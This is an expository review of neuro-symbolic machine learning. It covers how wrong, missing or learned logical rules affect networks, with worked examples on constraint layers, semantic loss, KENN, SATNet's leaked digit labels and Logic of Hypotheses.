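Vision-language models have learned from huge numbers of captioned pictures, and captions mention pedestrians and red lights separately, so these models could label the concepts at little cost. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues expect this kind of pretraining to work like a mixture of concept labels and multi-task training, but they also cite studies from 2025 in which these models misidentified even basic visual concepts. Marra and colleagues add that systems that take their concepts from a pretrained model inherit its misunderstandings as well as its knowledge.

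The rsbench results are weak evidence about how useful this approach is with the far more capable models of 2026. Bortolotti and colleagues used CLIP, which dates from 2021, and they used it to process the images, not to name the concepts. Whichever model supplies the labels, people can check a sample of them against their own, which takes much less work than labelling the whole training set.

### Guarantees about symbols

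DeepProbLog guarantees that its driving decisions follow from the traffic rules and its predicted concepts, but not that those concepts are correct. On BDD-OIA, the guarantee held even though the concept F1 was 39.4. A formal proof has the same limitation. If an ambulance's model has swapped the concepts "pedestrian" and "red light", a proof that the ambulance always stops when "pedestrian" is true establishes only that it always stops at red lights. The model's explanations would also be wrong, because it would report a red light after stopping for a pedestrian.

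Shortcuts do no harm if people only need the final decisions and neither the rules nor the kind of input will change. Otherwise, someone has to check the concepts, because accurate final labels do not show that the concepts are correct. The most direct check is a test set with concept labels, which can be much smaller than a labelled training set. Without one, developers can train several networks and compare their concepts on the same inputs. If networks with accurate final labels predict a concept differently, the training data do not determine its meaning. Agreement is less informative, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

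If the check shows that a network has consistently swapped two concepts, exchanging their names fixes the error. A network that has merged two concepts needs new training, because its output is the same for both.

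## The effect of wrong and missing rules

Someone who means to write cat → animal may write animal → cat instead, or forget the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues classify a formula by comparing the assignments it allows with those the correct formula allows. An equal formula allows the same assignments. A permissive formula also allows some invalid assignments, a strict formula forbids some valid ones, and an incomparable formula does both.

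| Formula as written | Kind | Cat and animal | Cat, not animal | Animal, not cat | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬cat ∨ animal | equal | allowed | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| no rule | permissive | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| cat ↔ animal | strict | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| animal → cat | incomparable | allowed | allowed | forbidden | allowed |

A missing constraint is the most permissive formula possible, because it allows everything.

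Precision and recall can measure how wrong a formula is. Animal → cat allows three assignments, of which two are valid, so its precision is 2/3. It allows two of the three valid assignments, so its recall is also 2/3. These figures count all assignments equally, but the harm depends on how often each assignment occurs. The strict formula in the table forbids only one valid assignment, but that assignment is the correct answer for every image in a collection of dog photographs.

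### Wrong rules in a constraint layer

Suppose a network looks at a photograph of a dog and assigns a probability of 0.1 to "cat" and 0.9 to "animal". If the labels are independent, the correct combination, "animal, not cat", has a probability of 0.81. A semantic probabilistic layer with the strict rule cat ↔ animal sets this to zero. The two remaining combinations, "cat and animal" and "neither cat nor animal", are both wrong, and their probabilities rise from 0.09 to 0.5 each.

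Training cannot fix this, because the layer multiplies the probability of the right answer by zero whatever the network outputs. The loss on the photograph is −log 0, which is infinite, and this at least alerts developers that a rule and a label disagree. If the training data contain no animals other than cats, developers get no such warning, and the system will mislabel every dog it is later given.

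With a permissive rule, the data have to rule out what the formula does not. "Cat, not animal" is never a correct label, so training on enough labelled pictures makes it improbable, though still possible for an unusual picture. In Bortolotti and colleagues' tests, a formula that allowed 1.75 times as many assignments as it should cost a layer only 0.01 to 0.03 in F1 score, whereas one that kept just 2% of the valid assignments cost 0.11 on another task. (Two correct formulas for that other task also came out 0.04 and 0.05 below the reference run, so the strict rule may not explain the whole drop.)

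### Wrong rules in the loss

A soft constraint never makes the right answer impossible, but it does bias the network. Suppose every training picture shows a penguin, labelled as a bird that does not fly, and the rule is bird → flies. The network is already certain of "bird" and gives "flies" the probability f. The rule then holds with probability f, so the semantic loss is −ln f, and the ordinary loss on the label is −ln(1 − f). With a weight of w on the rule, training minimises

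−ln(1 − f) − w ln f.

The derivative, 1/(1 − f) − w/f, is zero when

f = w / (1 + w).

With a weight of 0.1, the network therefore assigns a 9% probability to penguins flying, and with a weight of 1, 50%. The weights that worked best in Xu and colleagues' experiments, from 0.005 to 0.5, would give probabilities between 0.5% and 33%. With a cut-off of 0.5, the predicted label stays correct as long as w is below 1, but the probability is wrong for any positive weight. More labelled penguins do not help, because the penalty also applies to each new picture, which has the same effect as adding w wrong labels for every correct one.

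Unlabelled pictures make the bias worse, because the penalty applies to them but they have no label to counteract it. If there are nine unlabelled penguins for each labelled one, and the penalty counts equally for all of them, the effective weight is 10w. A weight of 0.1 then leads the network to assign a 50% probability to flight. The rule in the 2018 experiments was correct, and it helped most in this situation, with few labels and many unlabelled images.

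The calculation assumes that "bird" is fixed. If nobody has labelled the pictures "bird", the network can bring both losses to zero by no longer recognising penguins as birds, so a wrong rule about flying can make its "bird" predictions wrong.

### Missing lines in a logic program

Leaving out a constraint only makes the set of constraints more permissive. Leaving a line out of a logic program is more harmful, because anything the program cannot derive counts as false. Take a program with the lines "stop if there is a red light" and "stop if there is a pedestrian". Without the second line, the program forbids stopping and allows the car to drive on when a pedestrian is crossing and there is no red light. It is then incomparable with the correct program, meaning that neither program allows every decision the other allows.

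If the training pictures have only "stop" and "go" labels, the network can get the pedestrian pictures right only by reporting a red light. A network with correct concepts would have a high loss, and training would make those concepts worse. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) calls this the program pitfall and gives an example from CLUTRR, a set of short stories about families. A network trained with Scallop falsely reported that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program derived the correct answer from this error. A pretrained model that had not been trained through the program identified the family relations correctly, but the program was too limited to derive the right answer from them.

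### Learning how much each rule should count

The weight w in a loss normally has to be set by hand or by tuning. If training could adjust w freely, it would reduce w to zero, because that removes the penalty whether the rule is right or wrong. *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge* (Daniele and Serafini, 2020) describes Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks (KENN), which can learn a weight for each rule because the rules change the predictions themselves.

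KENN adjusts each output's score before the network converts it into a probability. For each clause, it divides a boost of size w among the parts, giving the most to the part closest to true. On the blurry photograph, with p(cat) = 0.7 and p(animal) = 0.4, KENN applies the clause ¬cat ∨ animal by giving 61% of the boost to "animal" and 39% to "not cat". Setting w = 1 raises p(animal) to 0.55 and lowers p(cat) to 0.61, while w = 0 leaves both unchanged.

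The ordinary loss on the labels now depends on the weight w, so training can adjust w along with the rest of the network. On the penguin pictures, the rule would raise the output for "flies" and increase the loss, so training would lower w towards zero. This requires labels that show when the rule fails. Because w is the same for all inputs, it cannot express "birds fly, except penguins", although the underlying network can learn to offset the rule's effect for penguins.

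Daniele and Serafini used Citeseer, a collection of scientific papers on six topics, to test whether the learned weights are sensible. Each topic had a rule that its papers cite papers on the same topic. Across 500 training runs, rules that held more often in the training data tended to get higher weights, especially when the training set was large. The rule for artificial intelligence held only about half the time, and its weight varied widely from run to run. Daniele and Serafini suggest that this weight depends on the network's random starting point, which determines which papers the rule influences most.

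The same rules were less useful as a fixed penalty in the loss. In *Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks for relational domains*, Daniele and Serafini (2022) compared KENN with semantic based regularization, which uses fuzzy logic to add such a penalty. With a quarter of the papers used for training, KENN raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while the penalty raised it by 0.8. When the systems could also use citations between training and test papers during training, KENN's gain was 7.4 points and the penalty's was 6.2. The smaller gap suggests that much of KENN's advantage came from applying the rules at prediction time, and less from learning their weights.

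### Confidences, votes and candidate rules

A developer who knows how often a rule holds can set its strength directly, as with Hu and colleagues' rule confidences, described earlier. One common scheme multiplies the probability of every combination of outputs that breaks the rule by e^(−λ). Suppose the rule is that birds fly, but 10% of birds do not. If the network assigns a 50% probability to a bird flying, the factor must be 1/9, so λ ≈ 2.2. The developer must know the 10% figure in advance, and it must still be right for the pictures the system will process.

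Weak supervision, a family of methods for training on unreliable labels, can estimate the accuracy of several rules without any correct labels. It treats each rule as an annotator who labels some examples and abstains on the others. Suppose three rules answer the same yes-or-no question with accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃, all above 50%, and make their mistakes independently. Rules 1 and 2 then agree with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and the same formula holds for the other pairs. If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of examples, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%.

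The only other solution is accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, so the method has to assume that the rules are right more often than not. It also assumes that the rules make mistakes independently. If two rules come from the same mistaken textbook, their agreement makes both look accurate. Some versions train a second network to estimate whether a rule applies to each example. These typically need a few examples on which someone has confirmed that the rule is right.

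Sometimes the developer can list possible rules but does not know which is correct. The system in *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) had to identify the operation connecting its inputs to the labels from up to five candidates (addition, multiplication, exclusive or, maximum and minimum). It always chose the right one when the data were clean. As the researchers added noise to the observed facts, performance stayed steady at first, then collapsed between noise levels of 0.5 and 0.7 for addition and exclusive or, and between 0.7 and 0.8 for multiplication. A system like this can therefore seem robust until shortly before it fails. Logic of Hypotheses, a language for formulas with undecided parts, also lets training choose among doubtful rules.

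### Deleting and corrupting rules on purpose

*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* compares hard and soft versions of the same faulty rules, where the soft version uses the factor e^(−λ). Song and Hoehndorf proved that if mistakes in the soft rules change each combination's total penalty by at most 1, they change its prior probability by at most a factor of e², or about 7.4. With hard rules, a single mistake can exclude a combination that really occurs.

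One experiment tested a strict rule on a task with three handwritten bits. The network learned only from the answer to a logical formula. The rule allowed three of the eight possible combinations of bits, but the data also contained others. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Use of the rule | Answers correct | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not used (DeepProbLog) | 99.9% | 0.775 |
| Hard | 100.0% | 0.520 |
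| Soft | 100.0% | 0.780 |

The hard rule badly damaged the concepts, but the damage did not show in the accuracy of the answers. The soft version did no harm but barely helped. Its lead over DeepProbLog was tiny compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of more than 0.2).

Deleting rules had very uneven effects. In a digit-addition task, concept F1 was 0.498 with the full set of rules. It fell to 0.260 without a rule about the order of the two digits, and to 0.211 when a rule about odd and even digits was also removed. With no optional rules, it was 0.222. Almost all the benefit came from the rule about order, because the sum does not show which digit is on the left. The researchers had built the data so that such a rule would hold. The share of correct sums stayed between 98.6% and 98.8% throughout.

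Song and Hoehndorf also deleted a growing share of the soft rules at random, and the inferred concepts gradually got worse. A wrong rule designed to favour a reasoning shortcut did more harm. As they increased the rule's weight, the inferred concepts moved further towards the shortcut. Song and Hoehndorf conclude that fixed weights give no way to identify unreliable rules.

When adding knowledge improves a model, the content of that knowledge may not be the cause. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) ran a series of ablation tests on methods that supply language models with outside facts. It found that most of the methods, if not all, failed to work as intended, and likened their effect to that of added noise. Comparing the real rules with deliberately scrambled ones would be an easy way to test constraint methods for the same problem.

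### What is lost when correct rules are missing

Measuring the effect of a missing rule requires tasks whose correct rules are known and can vary in complexity. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) presents NeSySy, a generator for such tasks. It produces a random formula and a neural network that maps random inputs to outputs. When an output breaks the formula, an exact solver can replace it with the nearest valid one, so every example in the finished dataset obeys the rules.

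They compared an ordinary network with three extensions of it. CCN+ is the constraint layer described earlier. Exact repair leaves the network as it is and uses a solver to flip the fewest labels needed to satisfy the formula. The sequential model predicts the outputs one after another, using the earlier ones as input, and is not given the formula. The table shows how many percentage points each extension added to the network's exact match as the number of clauses per variable grew.

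| Clauses per variable | Network's invalid predictions | CCN+ | Exact repair | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 |
| 4 | 4.0% | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 |

The task was hardest at about two clauses per variable. With more clauses, few valid outputs remain and the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes, so any method has less to improve. The changes for CCN+ are close to their standard errors and could be due to chance, but the downward trend fits the way CCN+ works. Buleshnyi and colleagues suspect the cause is its local, label-by-label corrections, which can turn a nearly correct output into a valid but worse one. *A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2026) likewise notes that networks with guaranteed consistency often do worse than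 the same networks without it. Worse results therefore don't show that a rule is wrong, since enforcing a correct rule imperfectly can also cause them.

The sequential model did best without any rules. Its predictions broke the formula in only 1.1% of cases with two clauses per variable, and in none with four. A missing rule therefore does less harm if the network can represent how its outputs depend on each other and has enough examples to learn from. The sequential model still can't guarantee that its predictions satisfy the formula, and Buleshnyi and colleagues propose combining it with exact repair.

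When the concepts were hidden, the rules helped small networks most. DeepProbLog, which was given the formula, beat an ordinary network when the formula was moderately restrictive, but its advantage shrank as the networks got deeper.

### Rules that hold only in the training data

A rule can agree with every training example and fail later. If all the birds in the training pictures fly, nothing in the data causes KENN to lower the weight of bird → flies, and a constraint layer never produces an infinite loss. Both will push the system towards the wrong answer on its first picture of a penguin. Marra and colleagues likewise note that whether rules help in a new setting depends on whether they are still valid there.

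A network trained without the rule would not necessarily do better, since it could learn that all birds fly from the same pictures. An explicit rule is at least easy to find and change. A developer can remove the formula from a constraint layer in minutes, although a network trained with the layer may depend on it. Training with a semantic loss spreads the rule's influence over the network's weights, so removing it requires more training.

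### Little data, useful rules and hidden mistakes

Rules help most when there are few training examples. On Citeseer, Daniele and Serafini measured a gain of 5.2 percentage points from KENN's rules when 10% of the papers were used for training, and 0.1 points when 90% were. At 25%, adding the rules was about as good as doubling the training data. In NeSySy, exact repair added 5.3 points with 80 training examples, 6.1 with 400 and 1.7 with 16,000. With a large dataset, the network already learns most of what a correct rule could add. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) call such knowledge redundant in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*.

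But a small dataset is also a poor test of a rule. If a rule fails in 1% of cases, the chance that 100 randomly chosen examples contain no exception is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With 1,000 examples, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Even if 100 examples all obey a rule, a failure rate of up to about 3% is still plausible. Small datasets limit learned weights too. On Citeseer, the weights matched the rules' actual reliability less closely when the training set was small.

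An example that breaks a rule does not prove the rule wrong, because the example's label may be wrong instead, as happened in ROAD-R. Someone has to check these examples, and a small dataset may contain only one or two of them, or none.

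## Learning the rules from data

If nobody can supply a reliable rule, a system may be able to learn one from examples. The simplest methods start with a list of possible rules and cross out every rule that a valid example breaks.

### Eliminating rules with examples

Four clauses connect the labels "cat" and "animal", and each forbids exactly one combination.

| Candidate clause | Combination it forbids | Picture that rules the clause out |
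|---|---|---|
| ¬cat ∨ ¬animal | cat and animal | a cat |
| cat ∨ ¬animal | animal, not cat | a dog |
| cat ∨ animal | neither | a cushion |
| ¬cat ∨ animal | cat, not animal | none |

After pictures of a cat, a dog and a cushion, the only candidate rule left is cat → animal. Constraint acquisition is based on this kind of elimination. It learns a problem's constraints from its solutions and sometimes also from non-solutions. Valid examples can eliminate a candidate but never confirm one. For example, without the cushion, the false rule "everything is a cat or an animal" would also have survived.

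An invalid example gives the missing information, because some rule must forbid it. Such examples cannot be collected from photographs, since no photograph can show a cat that is not an animal. Some methods therefore construct a combination of labels on which the remaining candidate rules disagree and ask a person whether it is valid.

Elimination can be very efficient. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues, 2025) reports that a constraint acquisition method from 2023 learned the rules of Sudoku from 200 examples in under a minute. But elimination needs a list of candidate rules, and the list grows quickly with the length of the rules. For the 41 labels of ROAD-R, there are 3,280 clauses with two labels and 85,280 with three. In its basic form, elimination also needs perfect data, because one cat wrongly labelled "not an animal" would delete the correct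 rule that cats are animals. It also needs symbols as input, so it cannot start from images.

### Weighting clauses made from templates

Inductive logic programming learns the lines of a logic program. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, illustrate it with even numbers. The system receives background facts (0 is zero, 1 follows 0, 2 follows 1, and so on), positive examples (0, 2 and 4 are even) and negative ones (1, 3 and 5 are not). One program that fits is

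even(X) :- zero(X).

even(X) :- even(Y), succ2(Y, X).

succ2(X, Y) :- succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y).

Zero is even, and so is any number two places after an even number. The background facts contain only "follows" (succ), so the system had to invent the relation "two places after" (succ2) and define it in the last line. The system can therefore add new relations, but only by combining existing ones.

Evans and Grefenstette's system, ∂ILP, generates every clause that fits a template, which fixes how many extra variables a clause may use and whether it may refer to invented relations. A traditional system would then switch each clause on or off until the program derived all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. If one example has the wrong label, no such program may exist. ∂ILP replaces the switches with continuous weights and derives conclusions with degrees of truth, so it can learn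 the weights by gradient descent even if a few examples don't fit. It still performed reasonably well when up to 20% of the training labels were wrong.

∂ILP also worked on images of digits, with the help of a network trained to recognise them. Its main weakness is that it needs a lot of memory, so Evans and Grefenstette had to limit relations to two arguments. This excludes relations such as "X lies between Y and Z".

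### SATNet

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti et al., 2019) does not need a list of candidate rules. It introduces a network layer based on maximum satisfiability, the problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. The layer learns the clauses in a relaxed form.

To see how, write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. For the clause ¬cat ∨ animal, calculate

(−1 − cat + animal)².

If cat is true and animal is false, the result is (−1 − 1 − 1)² = 9. For each of the three valid combinations it is 1. An assignment that makes the sum of such squares small therefore tends to satisfy the clauses. (For longer clauses, the match is only approximate.)

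In this expression, "cat" has the coefficient −1 and "animal" has +1. SATNet allows any real number as a coefficient, so training can learn the coefficients. It also replaces each variable's value of +1 or −1 with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction. If the arrow is θ degrees from a fixed "truth" arrow, the variable is true with probability 1 − θ/180. A right angle, for example, gives a probability of 0.5. The layer keeps the arrows of the known variables fixed and turns the others one at a time until the sum of squares stops falling. Wang and colleagues derived how this solution changes with the coefficients and the inputs, so training can adjust both the layer and any network that supplies its inputs.

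For Sudoku, Wang and colleagues used 729 variables, one for each possible digit in each of the 81 cells. They set the number of clauses to 600 and added 300 auxiliary variables without a fixed meaning, but did not supply the rules of Sudoku. After training on 9,000 puzzles with their solutions, SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new puzzles, while the better of two convolutional networks solved 15.1%. To check that SATNet was not relying on the layout of the grid, they shuffled the 729 variables. SATNet still solved 98.3%, while the convolutional networks solved none.

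In a harder version, visual Sudoku, the given digits were images of handwriting. An untrained image network read them and passed its probabilities to SATNet, and the two were trained together. The system solved 63.2% of new boards. With an image network that read 99.2% of digits correctly, a perfect solver would have solved about 75%, since each board had about 36 given digits and 0.992³⁶ is about 0.75. The system seemed to have learned to read the digits and to have learned the rules of Sudoku at the same time. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at a leading machine-learning conference.

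### The leaked labels

In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020) found from the published code that the image network had in fact received labels for its digits. The training label for a board was the complete solution, and the loss compared all 81 cells with it, including those the puzzle had already filled in. This was harmless when the input was symbolic, because SATNet copies the known digits to its output. But when the input was images, the loss on each filled cell trained the image network on the correct digit for that picture, so each board supplied about 36 ordinary digit labels.

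When Chang and colleagues left the filled cells out of the loss, accuracy on visual Sudoku fell to 0%, even on the training boards, and the image network never read digits better than chance. The result for symbolic Sudoku did not change.

Even with the leak, eight of their ten runs failed completely. In the other two, the image network learned to read digits before SATNet learned Sudoku, so the system solved two separate supervised problems in sequence.

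Chang and colleagues also devised a much easier test, in which an image network sorts digits into ten classes and SATNet has to learn which of ten output labels matches each class. Some configurations did no better than guessing, and adding auxiliary variables could make learning fail completely. Accuracy reached 99% with careful tuning, which included giving the image network a slower learning rate than SATNet.

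### A partial repair

*Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) traced the failed runs to a bug in the code's gradient calculation and to the point in the network from which the code took its predictions for the filled cells. With both corrected, SATNet reliably solved about 66.5% of visual boards using the leaked labels.

They then removed the leak and trained the system in stages. An unsupervised method sorted the digit images into nine groups by appearance, with about 95% accuracy, and the image network learned to reproduce the groups. The system could now tell a 4 from a 7, but its groups were not yet matched to digits. The rules of Sudoku stay the same if someone renames the digits consistently, so SATNet could start learning them from arbitrary group numbers. A special loss then used the labels of the empty cells to find the best match between groups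 and digits, by comparing the cells in which SATNet predicted each group with the cells that contained each digit. Once the match was clear, Topan and colleagues held it fixed and trained the whole system in the usual way. The trained system solved 64.8% of boards.

The method fails if the groups are less than about 88% accurate, and four in ten runs of the grouping step fell below that. It also requires knowing that there are nine symbols, and the symbols have to look different enough to sort without labels. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reports that the repaired SATNet solved none of the boards in a harder dataset.

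### Visual Sudoku now

That paper's recurrent transformer, which processes the board repeatedly, solved 93.5% of SATNet's visual boards without labels for the filled cells. *What must be built in?* (2026) notes that, more recently, small networks applied many times have reached high accuracy on hard symbolic puzzles. Such networks have no explicit rules for a person to check. SATNet's rules are also hard to use. Defresne and colleagues describe an attempt to extract them as ordinary clauses, which worked for 4-by-4 grids but produced hundreds of thousands of clauses for 9-by-9 grids, too many for a solver.

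Defresne and colleagues' system learns rules in a form that a solver can use. A network receives the coordinates of two cells and outputs a 9-by-9 table, with a penalty for each pair of digits the cells could contain. For two cells in the same row, the table should have a penalty wherever the digits are equal and zeros elsewhere. For two unrelated cells, it should contain only zeros. An exact solver then looks for the board with the lowest total penalty.

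If this network is trained to predict each cell of a solved board from the other 80, it learns only some of the rules. Once it has learned that the digits in a row differ, it can work out any cell from the other eight in its row. The loss is then close to zero, so training no longer pushes the network to learn the column and box rules. It fails on real puzzles, where most of the row is empty. Defresne and colleagues therefore ignore ten random cells in each prediction, so that the row alone is often not enough to determine the cell.

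With this change, the network needed only 100 solved grids and a few minutes of training. It then solved all 1,000 test puzzles, each with 17 filled cells, the fewest that can determine a unique solution. When the researchers converted the learned costs into hard constraints, they got exactly the 810 that define Sudoku. (Each of the 81 cells must differ from 20 others, and 81 × 20 / 2 = 810.) The system will therefore solve any Sudoku given enough time, which no test set could have established. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (2025) describes another layer that learns Sudoku's rules, representing them as the coefficients of linear inequalities.

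The researchers trained on 9,000 visual Sudoku boards without labels for the filled cells and compared their system with two others. NeSy Programming learns rules about how many variables in a group are true. The ranges show the lowest and highest results from several runs.

| Method | Digits read correctly | Boards solved | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent transformer | 99.4% | 59.0–75.6% | 5.1 hours |
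| NeSy Programming | 99.6–99.7% | 92.2–94.4% | 4.7 hours |
| Defresne and colleagues | 98.8% | 92.1–93.4% | 3.2 hours |

These boards had 17 to 34 filled cells, so they were harder than SATNet's. Defresne and colleagues' image network was the least accurate of the three, and the solver got only about 70% of their boards right if it had to accept every digit as the network read it. The learned rules exposed many of the misread digits, for example when two 4s appeared in one row, and the solver corrected them.

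So a system can now learn both the digits and the rules from solved boards, whereas Konathala and colleagues gave CASPER the rules. But Defresne and colleagues still gave their network the position of each cell, the number of values a cell can take, and the assumption that every rule concerns a pair of cells. A rule that the digits along a line must add up to 20 would not fit that assumption.

### Leaving parts of a formula open

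People often know some of the rules, or can name a few candidates. Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, extend propositional logic so that a formula can express this partial knowledge. They add a choice operator, written with square brackets, which stands for exactly one of the formulas inside it. For example,

[a, b] ∧ [c, d] ∧ ¬e

represents four ordinary formulas, because there are two options for the first part and two for the second. A formula with no brackets is fully known. Training has to find the options that fit the data best.

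To make this possible, a compiler gives each option a weight between 0 and 1 and turns [a, b] into

(w₁ ∧ a) ∨ (w₂ ∧ b).

If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, this reduces to a, as does the alternative (¬w₁ ∨ a) ∧ (¬w₂ ∨ b). Bizzaro and Daniele recommend the first for a choice within an "or" and the second for a choice within an "and".

The weights have to single out one option. Suppose training has given three options the scores 2, 1 and 0. The system subtracts the average of the two highest, 1.5, which leaves 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. A sigmoid function turns these into the weights 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. Only the highest score stays positive after the subtraction, so exactly one weight is above 0.5. At each training step, the system also adds random noise to the scores, which makes it sometimes try other options.

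### Why Gödel logic allows exact extraction

Rounding the weights to 0 or 1 after training produces an ordinary formula. With most fuzzy logics, this formula may give different results from the network. Suppose the weights for [a, b] are 0.6 and 0.4, and a and b have truth values of 0.7 and 0. Rounding selects a, so the extracted formula is true because 0.7 is above 0.5. Under product logic, the compiled formula has a value of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the network's output is false.

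Gödel logic, which uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", gives max(min(0.6, 0.7), min(0.4, 0)) = 0.6, which rounds to "true". Rounding the inputs first also gives "true". The two results always match, leaving aside values of exactly 0.5, because the minimum of two values is above 0.5 exactly when both are, the maximum is above 0.5 exactly when at least one is, and the negation 1 − u is above 0.5 exactly when u is below it. Rounding before or after any of these operations therefore gives the same result, as it does for any formula built from them.

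This is a good reason to accept Gödel logic even though training with it tends to get stuck, which the added noise is meant to counteract. The agreement holds at every stage of training, so a developer can stop at any point and read the current formula. The formula describes the network faithfully, but the network may still have learned the wrong rule.

Exact extraction is also useful for what d'Avila Garcez and Odense call the neurosymbolic cycle, in which people put knowledge into a network, train it, extract what it has learned and start the next round with that knowledge. An inexact extraction would add new errors in every round.

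### Keeping or dropping a doubtful rule

A developer who doubts a rule can write it as [rule, true]. Since "true" adds nothing to a list of conditions joined by "and", choosing it drops the rule. For a set of doubtful rules r₁ to rₙ, the formula

[r₁, true] ∧ [r₂, true] ∧ … ∧ [rₙ, true]

covers every possible subset.

Suppose a system predicts wildfire risk, and one doubtful rule is that only places near people are at risk. The compiled choice has the value max(1 − w, r), where w is the rule's weight and r is its truth value. The training data include a remote forest that was struck by lightning and labelled "at risk". This example breaks the rule, so r is 0. When w is 0.6, the value is 0.4, which makes the whole prediction "no risk". Training therefore lowers w. When w is 0.3, the value is 0.7, and the rule no longer affects the answer.

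This choice either keeps a rule in full or drops it, whereas KENN's learned weights can keep it at partial strength. Both depend on examples in which the rule affects the output.

A reliable but incomplete set of rules K can be combined with a formula Φ that has open choices, as K ∧ Φ. Training then fills in the choices in Φ and does not change K. Because "and" can only add restrictions, this can repair a K that is too permissive but not one that is too strict. To repair a K that is too strict, K itself would have to be optional, as in [K, true] ∧ Φ.

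### The wildfire experiment

Bizzaro and Daniele generated 2,048 examples to test how much such knowledge helps. Each had a simulated aerial image and seven facts, such as whether it had rained. A place was at risk if it met three conditions:

- **Fuel:** there is forest, or there is dry vegetation and wind.
- **Dryness:** humidity is low, or it is hot and has not rained.
- **Trigger:** there is lightning or a power line, or the place is not isolated.

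An untrained image network had to learn to recognise forest and dry vegetation from the risk labels alone. The three conditions had 4, 6 and 5 candidate rules, with one correct rule each. The researchers compared four levels of knowledge.

| What the system knew | Selections to choose from |
|---|---|
| The complete rule | 1 |
| One candidate in each group is right | 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 |
| The fuel rule, and 11 doubtful candidates for the rest | 2¹¹ = 2,048 |
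| Only 15 doubtful candidates | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 |

On average over 20 runs, the system did better the more knowledge it was given. Whenever there were rules to learn, it also beat a version of ∂ILP that the researchers had adapted to the task, and its lead was larger in the last two rows. The candidates always included the correct rules, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an expert's list leaves out a correct rule.

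### Learning without candidate rules

A developer who has no candidate rules can build a general template from layers of choices. In one layer, each unit is an "and" of parts such as [x, true], each of which can include an input or leave it out. In the next, each unit is an "or" of parts such as [y, false]. Bizzaro and Daniele tested this approach on twelve standard classification datasets and compared F1 scores.

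| Method | Mean F1 | Gives explicit rules |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.89 | no |
| MLLP (product logic) | 0.87 | only after rounding |
| XGBoost | 0.86 | no |
| Logic of Hypotheses | 0.85 | yes |
| Rules extracted from MLLP | 0.84 | yes |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | yes |

MLLP, an earlier rule learner, lost 0.03 when the researchers turned it into explicit rules. Logic of Hypotheses lost nothing at that step, so it finished slightly ahead of MLLP. It trails the neural network mostly because of two datasets, which have 18 and 26 classes. On the other ten, it averages 0.87 and the network averages 0.89.

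The rules are not always easy to read. In a version restricted to an "or" of "and" clauses, the average number of clauses ranged from 9 to 31 across the seven two-class datasets. The terms available to the rules also came from outside the method, because a separate algorithm had first divided numerical columns into ranges.

The last test, visual tic-tac-toe, combined rules and images. Each input was a finished board made of handwritten digits, with 0 for X, 1 for O and 2 for an empty square. The only label was whether X had won. An untrained image network with three outputs processed each square, and the layers above it had to learn the rule for winning. The correct formula has eight clauses, one for each row, column and diagonal.

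Over 30 runs, the "or of ands" version had a mean F1 of 0.97 on the images. The extracted formulas scored 0.99, probably because misread images no longer affected them. In four runs, the system found the exact winning formula. A competing method that learns a network of logic gates scored 0.96 on the images, but its extracted formulas scored only 0.37.

### Why concepts and rules are harder to learn together

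In tic-tac-toe, the researchers did not specify what the system's three outputs should mean, so they had to work this out afterwards by checking which digits activated each output. In general, learning concepts and rules together leaves more room for error than learning either alone, because a mistake in one can compensate for a mistake in the other.

In the example of the car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, suppose the training data include all four combinations of the two concepts. If the network already detects both concepts correctly, only one rule fits the data, up to equivalence. If the rule is known but the concepts are not, there are 27 ways to assign the concepts, as calculated earlier.

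If neither is known, the network can represent "no light, no pedestrian" with any of its four output combinations, and each of the three "stop" situations with any of the remaining three. This gives 4 × 27 = 108 assignments. Many of them leave some output combinations unused, and the learned rule can give any answer for those, so 216 pairs of concepts and rules fit the data perfectly.

Eight of these solutions are harmless. The two outputs can be swapped, and either can mean the opposite of what was intended, as long as the rule is changed to match. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) counts these eight as correct and calls the other 208 joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the concepts, the rule, or both are wrong. In one of them, the first output detects "stop" directly and the learned rule is "stop if the first output is true". This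 model makes no mistakes in training but hasn't learned to recognize lights and pedestrians separately.

Such solutions can fail in new ways. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a model judges whether the sum of two digits is odd, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The training data contain no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. For such a pair, a model that has learned both wrong concepts and a wrong rule outputs −1, an invalid answer, whereas a model with wrong concepts but the correct rule still outputs 0 or 1.

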